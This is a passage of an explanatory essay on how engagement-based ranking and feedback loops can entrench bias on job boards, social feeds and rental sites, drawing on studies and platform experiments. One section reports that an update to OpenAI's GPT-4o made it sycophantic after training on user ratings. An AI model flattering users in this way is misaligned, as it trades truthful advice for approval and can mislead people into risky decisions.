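Ludwig and colleagues propose that algorithms should aim for what a person would choose after weighing all the information available at the time. They call this "reflective equilibrium", a term from the philosopher John Rawls. They suggest testing for it by giving a small random sample of users extra information and suggestions. Users who already choose as they would on reflection should be less likely to change their minds.

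Even a system that met this standard could discriminate, because some people are prejudiced on reflection too. If a recruiter would still prefer men after careful thought, a system that predicted his preferences perfectly would rank men higher.

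## When recommendations create the evidence that supports them

When a recruiter in a hurry favours candidates from one group, the recruiter's clicks train a model that helps decide which candidates recruiters see next. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes the data it learns from next. Depending on the system's design, the loop can make a small difference grow, preserve an accidental one or let it fade.

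### Clicks depend on what people see, and where

A job seeker who has not clicked on a vacancy may have seen it and rejected it, or may not know it exists, and click data don't distinguish between the two. In *How can AI improve search and matching?*, Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023) describe this problem in a recommender they built for Platsbanken, Sweden's largest job board. Their system treats a missing click as weak evidence of disinterest and gives much more weight to actual clicks.

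Among the items that people see, those in higher places get more clicks. Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems*, tested this by randomly shuffling some lists of recommended research papers. They estimate that the top place got 53% more clicks on one service and 87% more on another than it would have if position made no difference. *Performative Power* (2022) cites a study of search adverts in which moving an advert from second place to first raised its click rate from about 2.3% to 2.8%.

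Suppose the same effect applies to two equally good candidates whom a site happens to list first and second. Recruiters will click on the first candidate about a fifth more often. If the site ranks people by click rate, it will keep her first and collect more clicks that seem to justify her position.

To correct for position, engineers need to know how large its effect is. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) describes a site where people hire professionals, which randomised some of its rankings to measure the effect. It was large, but much smaller than the site had estimated from ordinary data, presumably because the more appealing professionals were already near the top. The site had therefore been giving too much credit for contacts won from low positions. Randomising the rankings had only small average effects on the number of contacts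 and matches.

### How a 5% advantage grows

Suppose recruiters click on 5.25% of the men's profiles they see and 5% of the women's, so the men's rate is 5% higher. The site begins by showing both groups equally often. After 10,000 views each, the men have 525 clicks and the women have 500. The site then divides the next round of views in proportion to those clicks, so men get 51.2% of them. Men now have two advantages, a higher click rate and more views, and their share of clicks rises again. In general:

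men's odds of being shown next round = their odds this round × (men's click rate ÷ women's click rate).

The odds grow by a factor of 1.05 each round. The split is about 62 to 38 after 10 rounds, 73 to 27 after 20, and 92 to 8 after 50, although recruiters' behaviour does not change. If the site had divided views in proportion to click rates instead of total clicks, the split would have stayed at 51.2 to 48.8.

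*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar result for software that uses crime records to decide where police patrol. In its model, an officer visits one of two areas each day, chosen at random in proportion to the crimes recorded in each so far. The officer can record crimes only in the area they visit. If a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% of the time in the other, the second area eventually gets all the patrols.

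"Eventually" can be a very long time, because the patrol model keeps every record and each new crime changes the totals less than the one before. If the model started with an even split and a large number of past records, it would still be sending about 21% of patrols to the first area when its records had grown a millionfold. The recruiting example moves much faster because the site uses only the latest round of clicks. A system that discards old data can therefore drift more quickly than one that keeps everything. The Swedish recommender used data from the previous 30 days.

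Evidence from outside the loop also slows the drift. In a second version of the model, residents report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby. If those reports count as much as the officer's records, the second area ends up with 53.6% of patrols, close to the correct 52.4%. If they have only 5% of the weight, it ends up with 71%. On a job board, applications from people who found a vacancy through their own searches could have a similar effect, provided the same model doesn't order the search results.

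Ensign and colleagues then simulated patrols using past drug crime records and estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. They paired the area with the most past incidents with the next highest. The top area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but in the model without residents' reports it came to receive all of them. The researchers assumed that officers and residents record crimes at the true rate. This assumption favours the software, because real records also reflect which crimes people report and which ones police look for.

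### When a chance lead lasts and when it fades

A loop can also preserve a difference that began by chance. When both areas in the policing model have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols is random, and it is more likely to be very uneven if the system starts with few records. With one past crime in each area, there is a 50% chance that one area will end up with more than three-quarters of the patrols. With ten in each, the chance is about 2%. Luck therefore affects new users and new adverts more than those with long histories.

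Whether the system can recover from bad luck depends on what it counts and which profiles it keeps showing. Suppose recruiters click on an average of 5% of the profiles they see, for men and women alike. In the first 1,000 views of each group, men get the expected 50 clicks, but women happen to get only 40.

A site that allocates views in proportion to total clicks will give women about 44% of the views in the next round. On average, they will then get 44% of the clicks, so the split has no tendency to return to even.

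A site that calculates clicks per view will estimate women's click rate at 4%. If it then shows only the group with the higher estimate, women get no more views, so the error is never corrected. But if it reserves 1,000 of every 10,000 views for women, those views will produce about 50 clicks each round. After ten rounds, the estimate for women will have risen to about 4.9%, and the other group's chance lead will have almost disappeared.

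| What the score counts | Who gets shown | If men's click rate is really 5% higher | If men have only a chance lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total clicks in the latest round | Both groups, in proportion to clicks | Men's share keeps growing | The lead has no tendency to fade |
| Clicks per view | Only the group with the higher score | Men get every view once the estimates are accurate | Women may never get another view |
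| Clicks per view | Mostly the higher-scoring group, with 10% of views reserved for the other | Men get 90% of views | The estimates converge and either group can lead |
| Clicks per view | Both groups, in proportion to their scores | The split stays at about 51 to 49 | The lead fades |

Accurate data don't guarantee similar chances. In the third row, the site has measured the 5% difference correctly, but it still shows men nine times as often as women because of the rule that turns scores into views.

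Ensign and colleagues' remedy uses the same logic as counting clicks per view. If one area gets 90% of the patrols and the other gets 10%, the system discards 90% of the crimes that officers find in the first area and 10% of those they find in the second. This cancels out the effect of unequal patrols, and in the Oakland simulations the patrols moved close to the correct split. The method still needs some patrols in both areas, since no adjustment can recover information about a place that nobody visits.

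### What simulated users do

Real recommenders rank thousands of items for people with different tastes, so their feedback loops are hard to work out by hand. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes who each chose one item per round. These users favoured items ranked near the top so strongly that the second item had to be about 1.7 times as appealing as the first to be chosen instead.

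When the researchers trained a recommender once, users' choices became slightly more alike and then drifted back. When they retrained it every round, choices became more alike than they would have been with ideal recommendations, and users got no extra benefit. This happened with all four realistic recommenders, which used popularity, item content, social ties or patterns in past choices. The users who benefited least from the recommendations were generally those whose choices had become most like someone else's.

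The simulation included users with common and unusual tastes but did not model gender. Its results suggest that people the model represents poorly may lose the most, but whether those people belong to a protected group depends on the service.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) presents a mathematical model in which a user's interest in an item changes in response to recommendations and can move to an extreme. A perfectly accurate recommender often speeds this up, because it keeps showing people what they already like. The best remedies in the model were continuous random exploration and a steadily growing pool of items.

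Other simulations measure effects on groups directly. In one from *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, users who received no recommendation left the platform and new users replaced them. One group eventually fell to 8.9% of users, even though it was not underrepresented at the start. Feedback loops can also benefit a group. *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a music simulation in which a correction for gender gradually led the system to make fairer recommendations by itself. It also notes that few studies had examined the long-term effects of such corrections between demographic groups.

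A more recent simulation, in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), started from real purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and listening histories from 366 users of the music service Last.fm. It retrained several types of recommender as simulated users made new choices. Users who relied more on recommendations could end up with more varied choices than those who relied on them less. But at any fixed level of reliance, each user's choices narrowed over time. Demand often became concentrated on popular items, though this depended on the recommender and the market.

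Some of the narrowing may come from how the researchers modelled independent choice. When simulated users ignored the recommendations, 80% of the items they considered were popular with everyone or already familiar to them. None of these models accounts for the fact that employers and applicants must choose each other, or that a vacancy usually has few places.

### Loops on live services

Evidence from live services is much more limited. Barlacchi and colleagues say this is because companies keep their data private, studies are short, and the results are hard to reproduce.

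The Swedish experiment measured how clicks on a job board led to recommendations, which in turn led to more clicks. The more clicks a vacancy had received in the previous month, the more likely the system was to recommend it. A vacancy clicked by 60 people had about a 50% chance of appearing in someone's recommendations, and if it did, it appeared in about 100 people's. In a randomised test involving 1.9 million users, people who saw their recommendations clicked on the recommended vacancies 44% more often than people who did not.

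But the loop was probably weak. Le Barbanchon and colleagues also randomly barred half of the vacancies from being recommended. The vacancies that could be recommended received only 1% more clicks in total than the barred ones, so recommendations added little to the next day's training data. The site displayed them at the bottom of the page, and most clicks evidently came from elsewhere. The researchers had also excluded any vacancy with more than 200 clicks in the past month, to stop the system from sending everyone to the same jobs. A service that consists mainly of recommendations could have a much stronger loop.

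*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied such a service, one of China's largest short-video platforms. For a week in 2022, the platform gave a small boost to videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep. The boost applied to a random tenth of users between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., and stopped for each user once one of the videos appeared in their feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

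The campaign backfired. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the boosted group during the campaign and still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. Over those eight weeks, games' share of the feed's recommendations was also 3.9% above its usual level, and books' share was 2.4% below.

Luo and colleagues argue that the platform had been showing some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. The boost forced the system to show them more, and their responses changed later recommendations. If they are right, this is direct evidence that missing data can keep a live system making poor recommendations, and that a little forced exposure can correct them.

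The lasting change in the feed supports some kind of loop, but its cause is less certain. Celebrity entertainment itself gained only 0.6% in the later weeks, far less than games. The campaign may have changed some people's late-night habits, and the feed may then have adapted to them. Users also became more likely to play the videos they were shown in almost every category, which fits either explanation. Seeing a reminder because of the boost increased late-night use by an estimated 93%, a surprisingly large effect for a video of under 30 seconds.

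Tests with automated accounts show how quickly a feed can respond. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) found that TikTok strongly increased the proportion of videos matching an account's programmed interests, typically within about 200 videos, or an hour and a half of viewing. But those interests were fixed in advance, so these tests can't show whether a feed changes what people want or reinforces a mistake. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests after three years and found that the results had changed significantly, and that small differences in how the accounts behaved also affected them.

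Experiments that reserve space for new material give platforms better evidence. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) describes a month-long test on a service with billions of users, in which a dedicated slot for new items increased the range of content shown by between 4% and 7.2%. Short-term engagement fell slightly. Some items went on to do well without the slot, which suggests they had lacked exposure rather than appeal.

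Feedback loops can distort even a platform's own experiments. Suppose a job board tries a fairer ranking on 1% of its users. If the new ranking learns from everyone's clicks, 99% of its data come from lists that the old ranking produced. The test therefore doesn't show how the new ranking would perform after learning from clicks on its own lists. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) formally describes this problem, and *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) discusses the related bias that arises when two algorithms train on each other's data. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) describes one solution, dividing both users and content between the two versions.

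These live experiments concern jobs, videos and users in general. Zhang and Kuhn studied discrimination more directly, using matched profiles on Chinese job boards. They found that only the gap in stereotypically female wording clearly widened over successive rounds. The claim that feedback loops steadily widen gaps between men and women on job boards therefore rests mainly on formal models and simulations.

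### How different lists can look like different tastes

A feedback loop can mislead both the system that learns from the data and the people who study it. Zhang and Kuhn point out that men and women may appear to choose different jobs when they have simply been shown different ones.

Suppose men and women have identical tastes and apply for one in ten of the jobs they see, whatever the type. A job board shows each man 60 logistics jobs and 40 office jobs, and each woman 40 logistics jobs and 60 office jobs. On average, each man applies for six logistics jobs and four office jobs, while each woman does the reverse. Anyone who looks only at the applications will conclude that men prefer logistics. If the board divides the next lists in proportion to each group's past applications, logistics will again make up 60% of the jobs shown to men and 40% of those shown to women.

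Dividing applications by views exposes the mistake, because the rate is 10% for both sexes and both kinds of job. To do this, the board must record every job it showed, including those nobody clicked on. The order of each list also matters, because a biased ranking adds to any bias in people's choices. Agan and colleagues call this combination a "double penalty".

Applications per view can still mislead if the job board chose who saw each job. In the same way, the women who saw the STEM careers ad may not have been typical. To compare interest fairly, the board would have to show some jobs to randomly chosen men and women.

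Even that comparison would measure only their current interest. If recommendations gradually change what people want, as the 2019 mathematical model assumes, women who have seen few logistics jobs for years may have become less interested in them. A random test would then show a real difference in taste that the board's earlier lists had helped create.

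## How job platforms compare with other services built on engagement

Social networks, rental sites and chatbots can learn from their users' behaviour much as job boards do. Comparing them helps show which problems come from ranking by behaviour in general and which are specific to hiring. Four questions apply to every service: what it measures, what that measure is a proxy for, who may be harmed, and whether anyone has shown that the ranking causes the harm. The table covers the first three.

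| Service | What it can measure | What the measure stands in for | Who may be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social feed | Likes, replies, shares and viewing time | Posts the user wants to see | Readers, and the public if politics becomes more hostile |
| LinkedIn's feed | Members' activity, alongside their position, industry and network | Posts that are useful at work | Members whose posts reach fewer people |
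| Home rental site | Requests, acceptances and bookings | A stay that suits guest and host | Guests whom hosts turn down |
| Chatbot | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | A helpful, truthful answer | Users who get flattery when they need advice |
| Job board | Clicks, applications and recruiters' replies | A suitable job and a suitable hire | People who could do a job but never see it, or whom recruiters never see |

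The fourth question is harder to answer because people can harm each other on a service however it ranks what they see. The best evidence comes from social feeds, where researchers have changed the ranking for randomly chosen users and measured the effects.

### What engagement ranking promotes

In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or staying on it for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how well this ranking matched what people wanted. In February 2023, for each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in a mixed order.

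The ranked tweets expressed more anger than those in the plain list (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Readers felt worse about those opponents afterwards. Overall, they wanted to see tweets like the ranked ones slightly more than tweets like those in the plain list (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the plain list's political tweets (by 0.18). Engagement was therefore a passable proxy for what readers wanted from tweets in general but a poor one for political tweets, a difference that was not visible in the overall average.

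*Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, suggests one reason with a theoretical model. In the model, a post's popularity score rises by 1 when someone clicks on it and by 1 + η when someone clicks and also likes or shares it. People with more extreme views like and share more often. Suppose two posts get 100 clicks each, and readers share the first 5 times and the second, which is more partisan, 20 times. If η is 0, the posts tie at 100. If η is 10, they score 150 and 300. A larger η increases engagement in the model, but also misinformation and polarisation. Giving extra weight to engagement likewise benefited the men who applied more readily on LinkedIn.

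The researchers also found signs of this effect in Italian and American surveys from before and after 2018, when Facebook began giving more weight to interactions such as comments and shares. This evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide, because people chose whether to use Facebook or get their news online.

Asking users what they want may not fully solve the problem. Milli and colleagues re-sorted about 20 tweets for each user by whether the user wanted to see more like them. The new lists were less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because they contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about as common as before.

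On Facebook, by contrast, Agan and colleagues found that users' stated interest favoured their own race or religion less than the ranking did. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be partly deliberate, so people endorse it on reflection. Their finding is limited by the small pool of tweets, because users might have welcomed civil posts from opponents if there had been more of them. A variant of their ranking that broke ties against hostile tweets reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side.

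Even the choice of whom to follow can be a poor guide to what people want. In *Frictions in News Consumption*, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026) studied more than 3,000 American Facebook users, who on average followed news pages that were more partisan and less reliable than they said they wanted. When the researchers gave some of them a simple screen for adding and removing pages, with no new information, 71% made changes. Their selections moved closer to their stated preferences, and the changes lasted at least four weeks. Information about reliability had no detectable effect on its own. Many people had evidently followed pages because friends or the platform suggested them, so a system that treats those choices as settled preferences would be learning partly from its own suggestions.

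### Switching the ranking off, and on

Showing people hostile posts and changing what they think are separate harms. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first during the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and more untrustworthy material on both, and less uncivil material on Facebook. But over three months, their political attitudes, knowledge and hostility towards the other party did not change significantly.

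Other experiments in the same project with Meta showed people less content from like-minded sources or fewer reshared posts. These also left attitudes unchanged, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*. Garcia (2023) concluded in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* that the results demonstrated the limits of adjusting feeds to reduce polarisation.

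Removing a ranking isn't the same as never having had one, though. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, assigned at random (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Of the 4,965 people who finished, about a quarter had previously used the chronological feed, so the experiment tested the effect of switching the algorithm on for them and off for the rest.

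Switching it on increased engagement and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure. For example, users were 7.4 percentage points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching it off moved the combined measure by only 0.02 standard deviations, which was not significantly different from zero. The group that switched it off was three times as large, so a reversal as big as the original shift would very probably have been detected.

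Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people followed explain much of the difference. Users who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in their chronological feeds than in those of users who had never switched. Users who left the ranked feed kept following the same accounts, so they still saw much of what the algorithm had led them to. A job board could face a similar problem if it corrected a biased ranking but kept the saved searches and application histories the ranking had helped create.

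But the two groups had chosen their original feeds and may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

The experiment shows that X's feed caused the shift in opinion, but not why the feed favoured conservative posts. These made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while the share of liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. Posts in the ranked feed also had nearly five times as many likes on average. The tilt could have come from learning from engagement or from a decision by the company. Elon Musk had bought the platform the previous year, but Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a right-wing tilt under its previous owners, so the change of ownership is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Repeating the test would now be harder, because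 X began ranking the "Following" feed as well in November 2025, according to a report cited in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026).

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) isolated one kind of content in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which Science published in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. In summer 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. For a week, the extension moved flagged posts down for some users and inserted extra ones for others,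 while control groups kept their normal feeds. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they removed nothing.

The researchers asked people to rate their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Ratings rose by 2.1 points among those who saw fewer hostile posts and fell by 2.5 among those who saw more. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each change is about as large as three years' rise in such hostility across the United States. The two effects were similar in size even though the first group saw 91% fewer of these posts than its control group and the second only 23% more. Both estimates are imprecise. The researchers also took the final measurements soon after the week ended, so the changes may not have lasted.

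This is strong evidence that the order of posts can affect how people feel about each other, but weaker evidence that ranking posts for engagement makes a feed hostile. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. The 2024 version of the study found no significant change in activity on the site. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that, in the published version, people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. A platform that made its feed less hostile might therefore lose a little engagement.

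### Does LinkedIn's feed favour men's posts?

None of these experiments tested whether a ranking treats men and women differently. In late 2025, women on LinkedIn tried to find out by presenting themselves as men. Lucy Ferguson changed her first name to Luke for 24 hours and reported 818% more views of her content than in the previous seven days (Hinchliffe, 2025, *Does white men's content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?*). Rosie Taylor changed only the gender in her settings and reported reaching 220% more people.

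Others got different results. Telford reports in *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men* that Cass Cooper, who is Black, reached fewer people when she posed as a white man and fewer still when she posed as a Black man. Some men and women who joined in saw no meaningful change.

LinkedIn's head of responsible AI, Sakshi Jain, replied that its systems "do not use demographic information" to decide who sees a post. Social Media Today quotes her as saying that staff had examined some of the users' comparisons and found gender had not influenced distribution. LinkedIn told Sifted that it checks for gender disparities across millions of posts, and TechCrunch's *OK, what’s going on with LinkedIn’s algo?* reports that the company uses demographic data only for such testing.

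The denial may well be true, but it doesn't rule out bias. Hinchliffe notes that LinkedIn uses members' position, industry, network and activity, all of which can differ between men and women. LinkedIn's job matching had also left out gender and still favoured men. One of the women who complained, quoted by Mathrubhumi, said that she didn't believe any line of code demoted women, but that bias could emerge through data and "reinforcement loops".

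The users' tests are weak evidence because the reach of a post varies a great deal by chance, and people with striking results are more likely to publish them. Suppose that one member in 50 sees her reach triple from one week to the next by chance. If 1,000 women change their profiles, about 20 will see it triple, and their posts could supply enough examples for a news story. Many also ran the test after their reach had fallen, when it would tend to recover anyway. Megan Cornish, whose views quadrupled, had been puzzling over a decline for months.

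Cornish had also asked ChatGPT to make her profile and posts sound more masculine, replacing words such as "communicator" with phrases about driving growth, so her result can't separate the effect of gender from the effect of wording. Telford describes a different test by the entrepreneur Cindy Gallop, who asked two men with far fewer followers to publish the same post as she did. Her post reached about 800 people, less than 1% of her followers, while each of the men's posts got several thousand views. Using the same post controls for wording, but an account's followers and past activity also affect its reach, and the test included only two comparisons.

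A test that changes a member's name or photograph has another problem, because readers see the change too. If they respond more to posts by men, the ranking may pass on their bias by showing those posts to more people. Changing only the gender setting avoids this problem, but it tests only whether LinkedIn uses that setting. The member's contacts, job history and subjects stay the same, so even a perfect test that found no difference would not rule out bias that works through them.

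A better test would compare many identical posts published at the same time by accounts that differ only in the author's apparent sex. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) comes close to this design on another network, Bluesky, by comparing copies of the same text in the same feed at the same moment across 64,853 sets of posts. A copy's rank was related to whether its author was new to the feed, which the wording could not explain. Researchers can also control the viewer. In *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set up automated accounts with male or female profiles and found that YouTube recommended different political content to each. A simple model that recommends what similar users watched reproduced the pattern.

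LinkedIn could also let outsiders examine its records. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025) describes a system that let researchers query 70 million LinkedIn feed rankings without seeing any individual's data. The researchers compared industries, not the sex of the people posting, but a similar method could presumably compare both.

Nobody outside LinkedIn has yet shown that its feed disadvantages women, and the 2025 tests are already out of date because the company has since rebuilt the feed around a language model. One of its executives told VentureBeat that the model has to reconcile members' stated professional interests with their behaviour. In November 2026, LinkedIn explained a further change to how it recommends posts from strangers (Hutchinson, 2026, *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system*).

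### When hosts choose their guests

On a home rental site, the harm can come directly from users. Edelman, Luca and Svirsky (2017), in *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy*, sent requests to about 6,400 Airbnb hosts in five American cities from guest accounts that were identical except for the name. Hosts accepted about 50% of requests from guests with typically white names and 42% from those with typically Black names. The gap was largest among hosts who had never had a Black guest.

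The researchers chose the hosts and wrote to them directly, so Airbnb's search ranking can't explain the difference. But the site did contribute by showing hosts a guest's name before they decided.

A ranking that learned from these decisions could make the discrimination harder to see. Suppose a site predicts which hosts will accept a particular guest and moves the others down the list. A Black guest would waste less time on hosts who would refuse, and the site's acceptance rate would improve. But the guest would also see fewer homes, perhaps at higher prices, and would no longer receive the refusals that revealed the discrimination. Similarly, if a job board recommends vacancies based on employers' past replies, its users may get more replies but no longer notice the employers who would have ignored them.

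### A chatbot that learned to flatter

Chatbots show that a deliberate signal can also mislead. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too agreeable. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains what happened.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery. In trials, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway.

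Timing may be a better explanation than haste, since a thumbs-up takes more thought than a pause while scrolling. People can rate an answer as soon as they read it, long before they find out whether the advice was good. Similarly, job boards receive data on applications long before they receive data on hires.

OpenAI's account is the only detailed evidence about the cause. The company had changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. It said that such behaviour could affect users' mental health and encourage risky decisions. Nothing in the account suggests that one group suffered more than another, so this is a case of a bad proxy, not discrimination. It could also become discrimination if some groups rated answers more often than others, because the tastes of those groups would then shape the answers everyone received.

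### What sets hiring apart

A chatbot that flatters one user takes nothing from other users, but when one applicant gets a job, the others can't have it. Space in a social feed is also limited, but an author whose post ranks low today can write another tomorrow, and the same post can reach a million readers. Employers usually have one position to fill and time to consider only a few people. If a recruiter reads ten profiles, the candidate ranked eleventh has no chance, even if her score is almost identical to that of the tenth. A biased ranking that moves a woman out of the top ten also gives her place to someone else.

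Small biases can also accumulate on job platforms, because job seekers and recruiters both choose from ranked lists. Suppose one ranking shows a vacancy to 10% fewer women than men, and a second shows recruiters a 10% smaller share of the women who apply than of the men. If everything else is equal, women's chance of being considered is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of men's. Rental sites have the same two-sided structure, but a guest who is refused can often book another home for the same dates, while a job seeker may wait months for another suitable vacancy.

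People who lose out in hiring are also less likely to notice it. The women on LinkedIn could see their view counts fall, and the Airbnb guests received a refusal, but a job seeker gets no list of the vacancies that a ranking left out. Skewed job ads are hard to notice for the same reason.

The legal position differs too. Equality law covers access to work, and in many countries access to housing, but it does not generally cover influence on political opinions, even though that influence may be bad for public life. LinkedIn's feed is an intermediate case because consultants and business owners find clients through their posts, but it is much less clear what legal protection an author has if their posts reach fewer readers.

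The harm from job rankings is easier to name than the harm from social feeds, but harder to measure. Researchers who re-rank a feed can survey its readers a week later. To measure lost jobs, they would have to change which vacancies people see and then follow those people through to hiring, which would take longer and could make participants miss real opportunities. Researchers could run a more limited test without a job board's permission by using a browser extension like that of Piccardi and colleagues. With users' consent, they could re-order the vacancies on users' screens without hiding any, and record whether men and women then applied for different jobs.

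## What platforms have done about it, and what the corrections cost

LinkedIn also reordered its recruiting search results to try to stop them from favouring men. Other companies and researchers have changed what advertisers can ask for, how much the system bids for each viewer, or what a model learns. Most of these corrections have drawbacks, which don't always fall on the platform.

### LinkedIn's re-ordered lists

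LinkedIn introduced its correction in 2018, and *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how it works. The model scores candidates as before. A separate program then counts how many men and women meet the recruiter's search criteria, using each member's inferred gender, and sets that mix as the target for the whole list. A recruiter who reads only ten profiles should see roughly the same mix as one who reads a hundred.

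If women make up a share p of the qualified pool, the number of women in the first k places must lie between p × k rounded down and p × k rounded up. The same rule applies to men. The program fills the list from the top. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the program takes that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise it takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate among all groups still below their maximum.

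The invented list below shows the result when 40% of the qualified candidates are women.

| Place | Ranked by score alone | Minimum number of women so far | Re-ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, 95 | 0 | Man, 95 |
| 2 | Man, 94 | 0 | Man, 94 |
| 3 | Man, 93 | 1 | Woman, 89 |
| 4 | Man, 91 | 1 | Man, 93 |
| 5 | Man, 90 | 2 | Woman, 86 |
| 6 | Woman, 89 | 2 | Man, 91 |
| 7 | Man, 88 | 2 | Man, 90 |
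| 8 | Man, 87 | 3 | Woman, 84 |
| 9 | Woman, 86 | 3 | Man, 88 |
| 10 | Man, 85 | 4 | Woman, 82 |

The number of women rises from two to four, and the average score drops from 89.8 to 89.2. The men who scored 87 and 85 lose their places to women who scored 84 and 82. Whether this is unfair to the men depends on why the women scored lower. LinkedIn's score reflects how likely a candidate is to reply as well as how qualified they seem. If the women scored lower only because women reply less often, the original order penalised them for something unrelated to ability. If the scores measured ability accurately, the two men would have a reasonable complaint.

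LinkedIn tested the program for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, and a randomly chosen half got the re-ordered lists. The proportion of searches that met the minimum for both sexes at every position rose from 33% to 95%. In the top 100, the worse-off sex had on average about 77% of its target share with the old ranking and 99% with the new one. Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number candidates answered positively changed significantly. LinkedIn then extended the system to all recruiters. The test is good evidence that recruiters lost little, but Geyik and colleagues did not report whether more women were hired.

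LinkedIn chose to correct the finished list because the method works with any model. Removing gender's influence from the training data is harder because so many other details reveal it. But with four or more groups, such as combinations of sex and race, the version LinkedIn adopted can reach a point where two groups both need the next place on the list and only one can have it.

In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) tested the search tool without LinkedIn's knowledge. They inferred candidates' sex mainly from first names, which agreed with their own manual labels 95% of the time. In nearly every search for a specific job, women made up a smaller share of the first 25 results than of the whole list. The gap had almost disappeared by the 100th result.

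Behzad and colleagues conclude that LinkedIn probably still applies some correction, but that it works less well near the top of the list. The disappearing gap is weak evidence for this, because as a reader moves down any list, the mix of people seen so far approaches the mix in the whole list. In six of the eight searches with the most complete data, the whole list had fewer than 200 people.

The shortage near the top is more informative, because rounding can leave women short by less than one place, as at the second place in the invented list, but can't explain a larger shortage. However, the researchers used a cheaper version of the recruiting service that shows only people within three connections of the searcher, and LinkedIn may calculate its target from a different pool.

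### Meta's limits on targeting

Meta began by restricting advertisers. Its *Special Ad Categories*, a developer page updated in May 2026, sets out the current rules for ads offering jobs, housing or financial products. The rules apply to advertisers based in the United States and to ads shown there, in Canada or in Europe. An employer must include all genders and, generally, all ages from 18 up. It can't select postcodes, target people who resemble those on an existing customer list, or set different bids for different groups.

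These limits stop an employer from hiding a job from women, but they don't change the platform's own predictions. Facebook's delivery of ads for drivers and software engineers was still skewed in February 2021, more than a year after the American rules took effect. Meta (2023) acknowledged that people's interests and activity could affect who sees an ad even without such targeting. The limits also prevent employers who want to reach more women from running a separate women's campaign, like the one Facebook refused to run for Lambrecht and Tucker.

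### The Variance Reduction System

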